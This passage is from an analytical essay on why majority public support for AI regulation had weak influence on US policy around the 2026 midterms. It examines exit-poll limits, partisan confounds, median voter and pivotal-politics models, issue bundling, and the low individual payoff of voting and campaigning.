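Salience can also change suddenly. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, compares the present with January 2020, shortly before public concern about COVID surged. He expects visible job losses or hacking incidents to raise concern about AI in a similar way. A reader replied that arguments about immigration would overshadow the job losses and that hacking directly affects too few people. Herd conceded that AI is not yet very salient to many people. The evidence so far gives the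 reader some support on hacking, since voters surveyed by Pew still ranked AI 11th more than two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. There has been no comparable test of large job losses.

### What the exit poll can and cannot measure

The exit poll figures from NBC, CBS and the Associated Press all come from one survey, the Voter Poll, so they do not confirm each other. The research firm SSRS conducts the poll for a group of news organisations. It combines the traditional exit poll with AP VoteCast, an earlier survey of voters (SSRS, 2025).

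Most of the interviews take place before Election Day. For 2026, AP described a plan for about 75,000 interviews by phone, text and online across all 50 states, and about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. Some of the earlier respondents belong to a panel that recruits partly through internet advertising, and SSRS combines their answers with those of randomly chosen voters. AP (2026) gives a margin of sampling error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample, but the real uncertainty is larger, as it is for other polls that include volunteers.

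Agiesta (2025) explained in *What to know about exit polls and how they've changed* that SSRS adjusts its interviews to match the official results after the count. This corrects the balance between Democratic and Republican voters, but SSRS can't correct the answers about AI in the same way because there is no official count of why people voted as they did. In *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, Edwards-Levy (2025) advised readers to treat exit polls as estimates, especially the earliest numbers. Later revisions are unlikely to change AI's relative position, because more than 30 points separate it from corruption and the cost of living.

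The question's wording is a more serious problem. The Cato Institute calls this item "AI and data centers", AP and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls it "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin shorten it to "data centers". If the question mentioned only data centers, voters were judging the facilities rather than AI itself. With any of these wordings, the 56% does not measure how many people voted on AI safety concerns.

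Pew avoided this by asking about data centres separately. It found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, including 43% who dislike such leaders "a lot", while 8% like them. Dislike this strong could plausibly affect some votes, though over local construction rather than AI safety.

#### How many voters expect AI to harm society

Some accounts of the exit poll report that 57% of voters expect AI to harm society, while others report two-thirds. CBS News says on its own pages only that most voters see AI doing more harm than good. The state results fit the lower figure better. According to the Cato Institute, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi said AI will hurt society.

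Two-thirds would be surprisingly high, even though these three states do not represent the country and a more Democratic electorate would probably be more pessimistic. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which used a similar question, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. A national figure of two-thirds would exceed even the share among Democrats.

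The confusion may also come from that October poll, in which 57% of adults said AI was bad for society and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres. Someone who mixed up the two questions, or the two polls, could have reported that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do harm. The best estimate for the exit poll is therefore about 57%.

### Why the Democratic lean does not show that AI changed votes

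In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to have backed the Democratic candidate. This pattern could appear even if AI had not changed any votes, so it does not show that AI won these votes for the Democrats.

In Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026), 44% of registered voters preferred a Democrat for the House and 36% preferred a Republican. AI was very important to 54% of the Democratic supporters and 34% of the Republican supporters. So about 24% of all registered voters backed a Democrat and called AI very important (0.44 × 54%), while about 12% backed a Republican and said the same (0.36 × 34%). Democrats therefore led by roughly two to one among people who called AI very important, compared with 55% to 45% among all supporters of the two parties. This lead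 doesn't show that AI influenced anyone's vote, because it would be the same if all these people had chosen a party years earlier.

Democratic voters had good reason to answer differently. Partisans often learn which issues matter from their own party's candidates. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that Democrats had united against data centres about a year before the election, while Republicans had to weigh local anger against Trump's support for the industry. A committed Democrat who heard candidates attack data centres all year might sincerely call the issue crucial, but would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned it.

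Democratic supporters also called more issues very important overall, an average of about nine of the 16 in Pew's survey, compared with about seven among Republican supporters. The difference between the parties on AI is smaller when issues are compared by rank instead of percentage. AI ranked ninth among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican supporters.

Opposition to Trump is another possible explanation. About 4 in 10 voters told exit pollsters they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to him. People who dislike the president have a reason both to vote for Democrats and to distrust an industry he supports. When CBS News (2026) analysed how Democrats won, it pointed to the economy and a rejection of Trump's policies and did not mention AI.

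Republican voters are the clearest evidence that disliking data centres need not change a person's vote. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, according to CBS News, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some may have had a Republican candidate who also opposed data centres, and so faced no conflict. Others presumably cared more about other issues, which is the effect of issue bundling.

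Many voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In July, Pew Research Center asked which party people agreed with more on AI policy, and 23% chose the Republicans, 22% the Democrats and 51% neither (*Appendix*, 2026). No more than about a third chose neither on any of the other 11 policy issues. AP reported that voters were still split in November on which party would handle AI better. Voters who saw little difference had little reason to choose a party because of AI, though a candidate with a clearer position could still have won some of them.

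#### An attempt to separate AI from party

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes a survey that, unlike the exit poll, took party into account. In August 2026, researchers interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% intended to vote for the local Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers adjusted for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics.

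This weakens the simplest objection, that opponents of data centres were just Democrats to begin with, but other objections remain. Two people who both call themselves independent conservatives may feel very differently about Trump, and that difference could affect both their vote and their view of data centres. The survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether they formed their view of data centres before choosing a candidate. Some may have chosen a Democrat first and then adopted that candidate's position. The researchers are rightly cautious in places, writing that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses, but the article's headline makes a much stronger claim.

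### What would show an effect on votes

A panel study, which interviews the same people several times, could show whether their opinions on AI came before a change in how they planned to vote. Researchers would record respondents' opinions on AI and voting intentions early in the year, before the parties had campaigned on the issue, then ask after the election how they had voted. If, among people who first intended to vote Republican, those who already wanted stricter AI rules switched to the Democrats more often than the rest, they could not have adopted that opinion from the party after switching. The researchers would still have to consider other differences between the groups, such as how badly inflation had hurt them. A panel could also show whether concern about AI led people to vote who would otherwise have stayed home.

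An experiment with randomised candidate profiles would account for those other differences. It works like the seven-country experiment on AI policies, except that people choose between candidates. Each profile lists a party, a position on AI and positions on issues such as taxes and health care, all assigned at random. If candidates who support mandatory safety tests win 53% of their contests and otherwise similar candidates who oppose them win 47%, the position on AI is worth six percentage points. Researchers can compare that number with the effect of party or of a position on taxes to measure directly how much AI weighs in people's choices.

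The profiles need party labels because without them, people would have less information and would probably give AI more weight than they do in a real election. Even with the labels, the profiles mention AI to people who might never hear about it during a campaign, so the result would show how much AI could matter if voters knew where the candidates stood.

Neither kind of study appears to have been published on AI and the 2026 midterm vote by early December. The nearest evidence comes from Blue Rose Research, which tested more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. It estimated that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did.

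These experiments test cause and effect more directly than an exit poll does, but they measure what people say in a survey after watching a video. In a campaign, voters would also see the other side's advertisements and could forget both in the weeks before voting. In the sample script, the speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, protected incomes of up to $250,000, health care without premiums and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have responded more to the promises than to the warning about AI. The script does not mention safety tests or loss of control, so a candidate who campaigned on those issues might not get the same response.

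## What the median voter model predicts and where it breaks

In the median voter model, people vote for the candidate whose policy is closest to the one they prefer, so both candidates end up offering what the voter in the middle wants. Most people want stricter AI rules, so something the model leaves out must explain why public opinion has had so little effect.

### The theorem and its proof

The economist Duncan Black published the result in 1948. His set-up, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum comment *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, is a committee with an odd number of members. The motions lie in order along a line, and the members' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member likes a motion less the further it lies from his or her favourite in either direction. Each motion faces every other in a majority vote. Under these conditions the committee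 adopts the median member's favourite, as Vlek explains in *Duncan Black*.

Anthony Downs applied the median voter idea to elections in 1957. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) summarises his version. Two candidates who care only about winning take positions on a single issue, and people vote on those positions. Both candidates end up promising the median voter's favourite policy, and the winner carries it out.

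If five voters' favourite levels of AI regulation are 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest), the median voter is the one at 7. When one candidate proposes 7 and the other 4, the voters at 7, 8 and 9 choose the first candidate, because 4 is further from what each of them wants. The voters at 2 and 5 choose the second, so the candidate at 7 wins three votes to two.

No other policy can beat 7 in a majority vote. The voters at 7, 8 and 9 prefer 7 to any lower policy, the voters at 2, 5 and 7 prefer it to any higher one, and each group is a majority. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter and everyone on one side of the median are always more than half.

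Candidates who want to win therefore have a reason to move to 7. Suppose they start at 4 and 9. The candidate at 9 leads with the voters at 7, 8 and 9. The candidate at 4 can then move to 7 and win with the voters at 2, 5 and 7. The other candidate can avoid losing only by proposing 7 as well, and then neither can gain by moving away.

The outcome depends only on the middle voter's position, not on how far away the others are. If the voter at 9 becomes alarmed enough to want 10, the median stays at 7, but if the voter at 5 moves to 8, the median becomes 8. So the model implies that politicians gain nothing by responding when people who already want strict rules become more frightened.

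### What the model predicts for AI

If most voters want strict rules, so does the median voter, and the model predicts strict rules. The AI Policy Institute's polling comes close to the head-to-head votes between policies that Black described. Likely voters preferred mandatory standards to both alternatives, which were no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

The model can therefore explain why Congress has not banned more powerful AI systems, but not why it has not passed mandatory standards. On its own, it predicts strong public influence, so it can explain weak influence only if at least one of its assumptions fails. Several could fail, including the assumptions that voters decide on a single issue, that candidates will say and do whatever wins, and that a bare majority is enough to make law.

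### Several issues at once

When voters care about two issues, there is usually no policy that beats all others. For example, an engineer, a nurse and a retiree might vote on packages of AI rules and taxes, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The engineer wants light AI rules and low taxes (2, 2), the nurse wants moderate rules and high taxes (5, 8), and the retiree wants strict rules and low taxes (8, 2). Each votes for the package closer to their favourite. The table shows how far each package is from each voter's favourite.

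| Package (AI rules, taxes) | Engineer (2, 2) | Retiree (8, 2) | Nurse (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Second: (4, 3) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Third: (6, 5) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The first package contains the median position on each issue, but it loses to the second, which the engineer and the nurse prefer. The second loses to the third, which the nurse and the retiree prefer. But the engineer and the retiree prefer the first package to the third, so each package loses a majority vote to one of the others.

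Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a stable winner exists. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) describes his condition and extends it to very large electorates. For a package to be a stable winner when no more than one voter has it as a favourite, all the other voters must pair off so that the two people in each pair want to change it in exactly opposite directions. With one issue this is easy, because the only directions are up and down. In the five-voter example, the voters at 2 and 5 balance those at 8 and 9. With two issues there are infinitely many directions, so an exact balance would be a coincidence. At the first package in the table, the engineer and the retiree balance each other on AI, but nobody balances the nurse, who wants higher taxes.

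McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that with several issues, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Whoever decides the order of the votes could in principle steer the group to an outcome that hardly anyone wants.

Other theorists doubt that real politics is so unstable. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that a series of votes is much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible procedures will probably end near the centre. A stricter voting rule can also restore stability. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, showed that under certain conditions no rival can defeat the average voter's favourite policy if winning requires 64% of the vote.

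The record on AI does not look like a cycle either. If majorities were cycling, Congress would keep replacing one AI law with another, but it has passed very little. Control over what comes to a vote is more relevant. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, give an example with four voters and five options, where an option needs three votes to defeat another. One option never loses but never defeats anything either, so the group ends up with it only if it starts there. They also note that a group may never reach an option that beats all the others if the procedure keeps that option out of the comparison.

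Mandatory AI standards could be in that position. Black's committee compares every motion with every other, but in Congress, leaders choose which bills reach the floor. In September, the second-ranking Senate Republican did not expect an AI bill to get a vote. This does not explain why leaders felt free to keep such a popular policy off the schedule.

### One vote for a bundle of issues

Issue bundling is one reason the median voter model can fail. Besley and Coate (2008) argue in *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* that bundling can prevent competition between candidates from giving the majority what it wants on a particular issue.

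Suppose 100 people choose between candidates A and B, and 75 of them want AI regulation, which B supports and A opposes. Ninety-five people vote based on the economy, 55 for A and 40 for B. The other five vote based on AI regulation, and all of them choose B. A wins 55 to 45, even though three-quarters of the voters want the regulation that A opposes.

Most of A's own supporters disagree with A about AI. Even if all 25 people who oppose regulation voted for A, the other 30 of A's 55 supporters want it. They choose A knowingly, because they think A would manage the economy better and they care more about that. The Republicans who opposed a local data centre in 2026 but still voted for Republican candidates may have made a similar choice.

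Callander (2025) makes the same point about AI policy in *Regulating AI*. Policymakers can ignore what a person wants on an issue if it won't change that person's vote or get them involved in any other way.

The example shows that A can oppose regulation and still win, but not why A would choose to. No voter in it picks a candidate for opposing regulation. If A had supported regulation too, A would have kept all 55 votes and removed the other five voters' reason to prefer B. A candidate who cared only about winning would have done so, as the median voter model predicts. Bundling therefore leads a candidate to oppose the majority only if something else makes the candidate want to.

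Besley and Coate consider three. The proofs are in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens’ Initiatives*, where voters care about public spending and about a regulation that most of them favour:

- The parties' own views. If a party's position on the regulation has no effect on its chance of winning, the dominant group in each party picks a candidate who shares its own view. The majority may then get its way on the regulation only if the party that agrees with it happens to win on spending.
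- An intense minority. If opponents of the regulation vote on it while supporters vote on spending, a party that nominates a supporter loses more votes than it gains. Both parties nominate opponents, and the majority has no chance of getting its way.
- An interest group. Contributions from a group that opposes the regulation can have the same result, and again both parties nominate opponents.

The first of these fits AI in 2026 reasonably well. Few people voted mainly on AI, and neither party had settled on a legislative plan by mid-September, so individual candidates could follow their own opinions. There is less sign that an intense minority of ordinary voters opposes AI rules, since very few adults think the government has done too much to regulate AI. Industry money is a more plausible source of opposition.

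### Candidates who do not move to the middle

Downs also assumed that candidates will adopt any position that wins and keep to it afterwards. In its strictest form, this assumption is false. It would mean that two senators from the same state both vote as the state's median voter wishes, since they answer to the same voters. But Lee and colleagues cite evidence that senators from the same state but different parties vote differently.

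A weaker version of the model could still be true, in which candidates move part of the way towards the middle because they fear defeat. Whether they do depends largely on whether voters believe their promises. A politician with strong views has a reason to abandon a moderate promise after the election, and voters who expect this will not reward the promise. But politicians who run repeatedly may keep their word to protect their reputations.

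Lee and colleagues tested the weaker version on the US House of Representatives. They reasoned that if fear of defeat makes candidates moderate, candidates in a weak position should moderate more than those in a strong one. To test this, they needed districts where chance had made one party stronger, because voters in safe districts also differ from voters in competitive ones.

Very close elections provide this, because luck largely determines the winner. The researchers took House races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48% and 52% of the two-party vote, which gave them 915 observations. Districts that barely elected a Democrat were similar to those that barely elected a Republican in income, education, region and most other respects. But holding the seat gave the winning party a large advantage at the next election. A Democrat was 48 percentage points more likely to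 win where a Democrat already held the seat.

The researchers then looked at how the winners of that next election voted in Congress. They used scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates members from 0 to 100 on about 20 important votes it picks in each Congress, with higher scores for more liberal records. The average score was 21.2 points higher in the districts that Democrats had barely won the first time.

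Some of that gap would exist even if no candidate moderated, because these districts were more likely to elect a Democrat again, and Democrats have more liberal records. Among members who had barely won, Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans. Multiplying this by the 48-point advantage gives an expected gap of about 22.8 points without moderation. If weak candidates also moved towards the middle, the actual gap should have been larger. It was slightly smaller, and the difference was not statistically significant.

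The researchers concluded that voters in general elections "merely elect policies", meaning that they choose between two positions but do not pull the candidates towards the centre. The result held with other measures of voting records, including one based on all recorded votes. Button (2018), in *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012 and found the same result.

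This is strong evidence against the idea that competition in general elections makes politicians moderate, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the scores summarise a member's whole record, most of it on issues where the parties have had fixed positions for years. Candidates may be more flexible on a new issue. Lee and colleagues also warn that their findings reveal little about whether House members represent their constituents in general, since voters still choose the winner and may influence the candidates earlier, in primaries.

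Lee and colleagues suggest that primaries may lead each party to nominate a candidate who represents that party's median voter. On many issues the two nominees would then be very different, but on AI both would support mandatory standards, since large majorities of both parties' voters prefer standards to no regulation. So candidates' failure to converge on the overall median voter can explain the public's weak influence only if nominees disagree with their own party's voters about AI. That can easily happen, because primary voters also have to cover many issues with a single vote.

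### Supermajorities and the veto

A majority of lawmakers who agree with the public may still be unable to pass a law. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the deciding vote in Congress is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. Nyhan (2010) calls the lawmakers who cast these votes the filibuster pivot and the veto pivot.

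If the 100 senators were lined up from the one who wants the strictest AI rules to the one who wants the lightest, the pivots would be the 60th and the 67th. Sponsors of a stricter bill must satisfy the 60th because ending debate takes 60 votes. If the president would veto the bill, they must also satisfy the 67th, because an override takes two-thirds of the Senate. The House has no filibuster, but it does have a veto pivot, the 290th of its 435 members.

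Suppose current AI rules are at 1 on the scale from 0 to 10. The median senator wants 7, the 60th wants 6 and the 67th wants 3. For simplicity, assume the House goes along with the Senate.

If the president is willing to sign, a bill at 7 can pass, because 7 is much closer than the present rules to the 60th senator's preferred position of 6. If the president would veto any increase in strictness, the bill must be acceptable to the 67th senator, who prefers the present rules to anything above 5. The strictest possible law then falls from 7 to about 5, even if the president never has to use the veto. If the 67th senator is content with the present rules, nothing passes, although 66 senators may want stricter ones.

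Existing policies that lie between the pivots cannot be changed, because each side can block the other. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Krehbiel's model, Congress passes fewer laws when this range is wider, and moderate policies are the hardest to change. Krehbiel argues that gridlock is common even when one party controls Congress and the presidency. In 2025 and 2026, Republicans controlled both, and AI legislation still stalled.

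But present federal rules for AI developers are close to the light end of the scale, where the model predicts that policy is easiest to change. If every senator wanted what their state's median voter wants, the 67th senator would probably favour at least some regulation. Large majorities favour a new federal AI agency even in the competitive states, and most Republicans nationally want stricter rules. The 60-vote rule and the veto should then lead to a weaker law rather than almost no law. They can block regulation altogether only when the pivotal senators want much less of it than their voters do, and bundling lets those senators keep their seats.

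The 2026 elections changed who the pivots are. In the outgoing Senate, a safety bill that every Democrat supports needs 13 Republican votes to end debate and 20 to override a veto. In the new Senate, it needs four to end debate and 11 to override a veto. The sponsors can therefore write a bill to win the vote of the fourth most willing Republican, who probably wants stricter rules than the 13th did. This count treats every Democrat as more willing than every Republican, which may be wrong for AI, since several Republicans have proposed their own safety bills.

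The same rules make it difficult to weaken AI regulation. Forty-one senators can block an ordinary bill that would override state AI laws, even if the president and a majority of both chambers want it. Callander points out that the rules also protect a regulator once Congress has created one, because opponents would need a supermajority to interfere with it. Both sides therefore have reason to fight hard over the first major federal law, which could be very difficult to reverse.

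### Where the model may still hold

The forum comment that quotes Black defends the median voter model by comparing it to Newtonian mechanics, which students learn first even though physicists have a more accurate theory. The comparison is fair if, as in physics, it comes with the conditions under which the simple theory works. Two such conditions are plausible for the median voter model.

The first is high salience. In the 100-voter example, A leads 55 to 45, so B would win 51 to 49 if six of A's supporters switched. At least 30 of A's supporters want regulation, so A could lose if one in five of them began to vote on AI. A could prevent this by supporting regulation before the election. A would then probably still win on the economy, and the public would get its AI policy without any change in who holds office.

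The model can therefore start working before AI is most people's main issue, as long as it is the main issue for enough people to decide a close race. In a safe district, where A leads by 40 votes instead of ten, 21 supporters would have to switch for A to lose, so A could ignore the issue for much longer.

The second condition is a separate vote on the issue. In a referendum, people can vote for AI regulation without giving up the candidate they prefer on the economy. No politician has to keep a promise, and the Senate's rules do not apply. In Besley and Coate's model, when both parties would otherwise nominate opponents of a popular regulation, citizens' initiatives give the majority some chance of success where it had none. The size of that chance depends partly on money, because interest groups can also spend on ballot campaigns.

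A referendum does not necessarily give the median voter's favourite policy either, because voters can only accept or reject what the drafters wrote. If the present rules were at 1, the five voters at 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 would pass a proposal at 10 by three votes to two, because the median voter, at 7, would rather have rules that are too strict than almost none.

The United States holds no national referendums, so voters cannot decide directly on federal safety standards for AI developers. Voters in some states can act directly on state matters, as they did on data centres in November.

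### Before and after salience rises

The versions of the model differ most in what they expect to happen if more people begin to vote on AI.

| Version | While few people vote on AI | If many people vote on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple median voter model | Strict rules, because most voters want them | The same strict rules |
| Several issues with no stable winner | The outcome depends on what leaders put to a vote | Still depends on the agenda, unless AI outweighs the other issues |
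| Issue bundling | Candidates can oppose the majority on AI and win | Candidates support regulation or risk losing |
| Candidates with fixed positions | AI policy depends on who wins for other reasons | Policy changes when new people win seats |
| Supermajority and veto | Little or nothing passes if the pivotal lawmakers are content with light rules | A law passes, but only as strict as the pivotal lawmakers will accept |
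| Referendum on AI alone | The majority can win although few people rank AI first | The majority can still win, probably after a more expensive campaign |

Only the simple median voter model makes a prediction about low-salience issues that the record clearly contradicts. It leaves out salience, so it predicts the same outcome whether the public mildly prefers regulation or will vote based on it.

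The other explanations are harder to separate because several may be true at once, but each predicts a different pattern in Congress. If bundling is the main obstacle, sitting lawmakers in competitive seats should begin to support AI rules as soon as they fear losing votes over the issue. If candidates' positions are fixed, those lawmakers will not change, and support will grow only as others replace them. If the supermajority is the main obstacle, safety bills should pass the House and win more than 50 supporters in the Senate, then fail for lack of 60 votes or because of a veto. The Congress that sits from January 2027 will be the first chance to look for that last pattern under a Democratic majority.

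## Why one citizen's effort seems to count for little

The other common explanation for the public's weak influence on AI policy is low individual efficacy, meaning that one person can do little to change policy. On this account, pressing for stricter rules is rarely worth one person's time, even if most people want those rules.

### The calculus of voting

The usual version of the argument starts with the decision to vote. Downs reasoned in 1957 that people vote if the benefit they can expect from it exceeds the cost. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for the satisfaction of voting itself. Geys, in *‘Rational’ Theories of Voter Turnout* (2006), sets out the resulting formula:

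*R = pB − C + D*

- *R* is the net reward from voting. A person votes if it is above zero.
- *p* is the pivotal probability, the chance that this one vote decides the election.
- *B* is how much better the person expects things to be if the preferred candidate wins instead of the other one.
- *C* is the cost of voting, which includes registering, getting to the polling station and learning about the candidates.
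- *D* is what the person gains from voting no matter who wins, such as the sense of having done a civic duty or the pleasure of backing a favourite.

In a large electorate *p* is tiny, so *pB* is close to zero for someone who thinks only of their own interests. Without *D*, even a small inconvenience would keep that person from voting.

Adding *D* explains why people vote, but perhaps too easily. Geys objects that if *pB* is almost zero, the formula reduces to *D* − *C*, so people vote for reasons that have little to do with choosing a government. Any behaviour looks rational if a theorist can assume that people enjoy it. *William H. Riker and Peter C. Ordeshook. 1968* (2006), a retrospective on the original article, raises the same worry about tautology.

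The formula is better at predicting changes in turnout. *Is it Rational to Vote?* (Dowding, 2005) cites a count of 33 studies, 28 of which suggest that more people vote when an election is close. But parties also campaign harder in close elections, so voters may be responding to the campaign rather than to *p*. The effort of voting also matters. People with a longer or harder journey to the polling station vote less often, and rain deters only those with a weak sense of civic duty.

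Civic duty gives people a reason to vote, but not to base their vote on AI policy. Someone who chooses candidates entirely on grocery prices fulfills that duty just as well as someone who chooses them on AI.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

In a US presidential election, one vote changes the outcome only if the voter's state is tied and that state's electors decide who wins nationally. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates this chance as the product of two probabilities: that a state is necessary for an Electoral College victory, and that its vote is tied if so. If the first is 1 in 10 and the second is 1 in a million, the voter's chance is 1 in 10 million. The estimates, made a week before the 2008 election, used forecasts based on state polls. Gelman (2016) gave higher odds for several states in the 2016 election.

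| Election | Where the voter lives | Chance of deciding the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Average across the country | 1 in 60 million | Gelman and colleagues |
| 2008 | New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire, Colorado | 1 in 10 million | Gelman and colleagues |
| 2016 | Maine | 1 in 5 million | Gelman |
| 2016 | Michigan, New Mexico, North Carolina, Florida | 1 in 3 million | Gelman |
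| 2016 | Nevada, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 1 in 2 million | Gelman |

Other calculations treat every voter as a coin toss, and their results vary enormously. Dowding reports that with a perfectly fair coin, the chance of deciding a presidential election is about 1 in 17,000. If the coin lands for one candidate 49.9% of the time instead of 50%, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. This method assumes we know exactly how the electorate leans, which forecasters don't. A candidate who polls at 49.9% could easily finish with 48% or 52%, and the chance of a tie depends on how widely the possible results are spread.

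*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) describes a lower limit on that probability, found by the philosopher Toby Ord, that avoids this assumption. It requires only the number of voters, the underdog's chance of winning, and the assumption that the probabilities of different vote shares form a single peak.

Suppose 2 million people vote for a governor and the underdog has a 20% chance of winning. The underdog could win with any of about a million vote totals, and the probabilities of those totals add up to 20%, so they average 1 in 5 million. If the most likely result is a win for the favourite, narrow underdog victories are more likely than large ones, so the chance of a near-tie is at least 1 in 5 million.

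Ord concludes that in a contested election, the chance that one vote decides the outcome can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. This limit applies to single-level elections, such as House or Senate races, so it doesn't apply directly to the Electoral College.

### What that chance is worth

A vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election is worth almost nothing to a selfish voter. If the better candidate's victory would bring that voter $1,000, the vote is worth $1,000 ÷ 10 million, or $0.0001.

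A vote is worth more to someone who cares about other people. Gelman (2005), in *Why vote?*, supposes that the better candidate is worth an average of $100 to each person in the United States, or about $30 billion for 300 million people. To someone who values everyone equally, a 1 in 10 million chance of securing that benefit is worth $3,000. Gelman assumes that people care much less about strangers than about themselves and divides this figure by 100, which still leaves $30. A larger population makes each vote less likely to decide the election but increases the number of people who benefit, and these effects roughly cancel.

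*Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) puts the expected value to others of a vote in a battleground state at $30,000 to $50,000. If that vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, a win by the better candidate would have to be worth about $1,000 to $1,700 more per person than a win by the other.

Some evidence suggests that people think about others when they take part in politics. In the 2001 British Election Study, 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups that people care about, such as pensioners, and 25% thought it was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. People also give small sums to national candidates who will never do them a favour.

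But a reader of Gelman's post objected that someone who gives every stranger a tenth of the weight they give themselves should prefer a penny for each of 6 billion people to $1 million of their own. Gelman accepted this and replied that nobody is consistent in every part of life. Concern for others can make voting worthwhile, but probably few voters reason this way.

These figures cover everything a president does, so a vote's value for AI policy alone depends on the chance that the winner changes that policy. Suppose effective AI rules would be worth $100 to each person, and one candidate's victory would make them 5 percentage points more likely. The vote's value then falls from $3,000 to $150 for the voter who values everyone equally, and from $30 to $1.50 for the voter who discounts others by a factor of 100. The 5 points must account for the chance that Congress passes a law and that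 developers change their conduct because of it. If both candidates would do the same about AI, the value is zero.

A person who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would value the benefit of good rules at far more than $100 per person. If they also care about others and expect the rules to work, political effort could be worthwhile for them even if it is very unlikely to succeed. The calculation therefore doesn't imply that AI safety should attract less effort than other issues.

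### Rational ignorance

According to Dowding, Downs worried more about uninformed voting than about abstention. A voter who picks the worse candidate usually loses nothing, because the same candidate would have won anyway. Political information is therefore worth only the difference between the candidates multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote, but acquiring it takes as much effort as if the voter were choosing alone. Everyone benefits from a well-informed electorate, including people who learn nothing, so each person is, as Downs put it, "motivated to shirk his share of the costs" and stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance.

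For example, it might take three hours to work out whether two House candidates would vote to require independent tests of advanced AI models. If 300,000 people vote and the underdog has a 20% chance of winning, Ord's method puts the chance that one vote decides the race at 1 in 750,000 or higher. At those odds, even if the better candidate's victory would be worth $1,000 to the voter, the three hours of research would be worth about a tenth of a cent.

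Downs thought ideology could save voters much of this work. People who know which party usually shares their views can guess where its candidates stand on a subject without studying it. This shortcut helped little on AI regulation in 2026, because neither party had a settled plan for regulating AI during most of the campaign.

Jeffrey Friedman objected in Cato Unbound (2013) that the long odds of casting the deciding vote can explain voters' ignorance only if voters know those odds. Dowding reports survey evidence that people greatly overestimate their chance of casting the deciding vote, and that few mention it when asked why they vote. Many people may know little about AI policy because it doesn't interest them, or because they don't realise there is a choice to make.

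Someone who has decided that information about AI is not worth the effort will probably ignore a campaigner's leaflet, but someone who just didn't know that the candidates disagreed might read it.

### Why a few firms organise more easily than the public

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or something compels or specially rewards them. This claim, which Ostrom quotes, became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

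One citizen's effort seems to count for little because of free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution, where each person benefits when others pollute less, whether or not they do so themselves. Governments therefore pass laws to force everyone to pollute less. A law can solve the problem among polluters or AI developers, but someone has to campaign for it first, and people can free ride on the campaign too.

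Suppose an AI rule would be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults, or $10 billion in total, and would cost five developers $400 million each, or $2 billion in total. An adult who spends $20 worth of time on a letter might raise the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, for an expected personal gain of $0.00005. A developer that spends $10 million on lobbying might lower that chance by 5 percentage points, for an expected saving of $20 million. Each developer would gain by lobbying even if the other four did nothing. An adult who considered only personal gain would not write the letter, even though the public would gain five times as much from the rule as the companies would lose.

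Five companies can also coordinate more easily. Their representatives can meet in one room and notice if a company hasn't paid its share. They can employ people to follow legislation full time, so rational ignorance is much less of a problem for them. They may still disagree about a particular bill or leave the lobbying to a rival.

Money is only one source of an interest group's power. Callander also lists the number of votes within an industry and its supply chain, public sympathy for the industry, and whether its voters live where the electoral system gives their votes more weight. The polls suggest that AI developers have little public sympathy, but they don't show whether money made up for this in the 2026 elections. Callander expects the industry's political power to grow as its business grows, so delay may worsen the public's disadvantage.

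### Comparing AI with issues that do move votes

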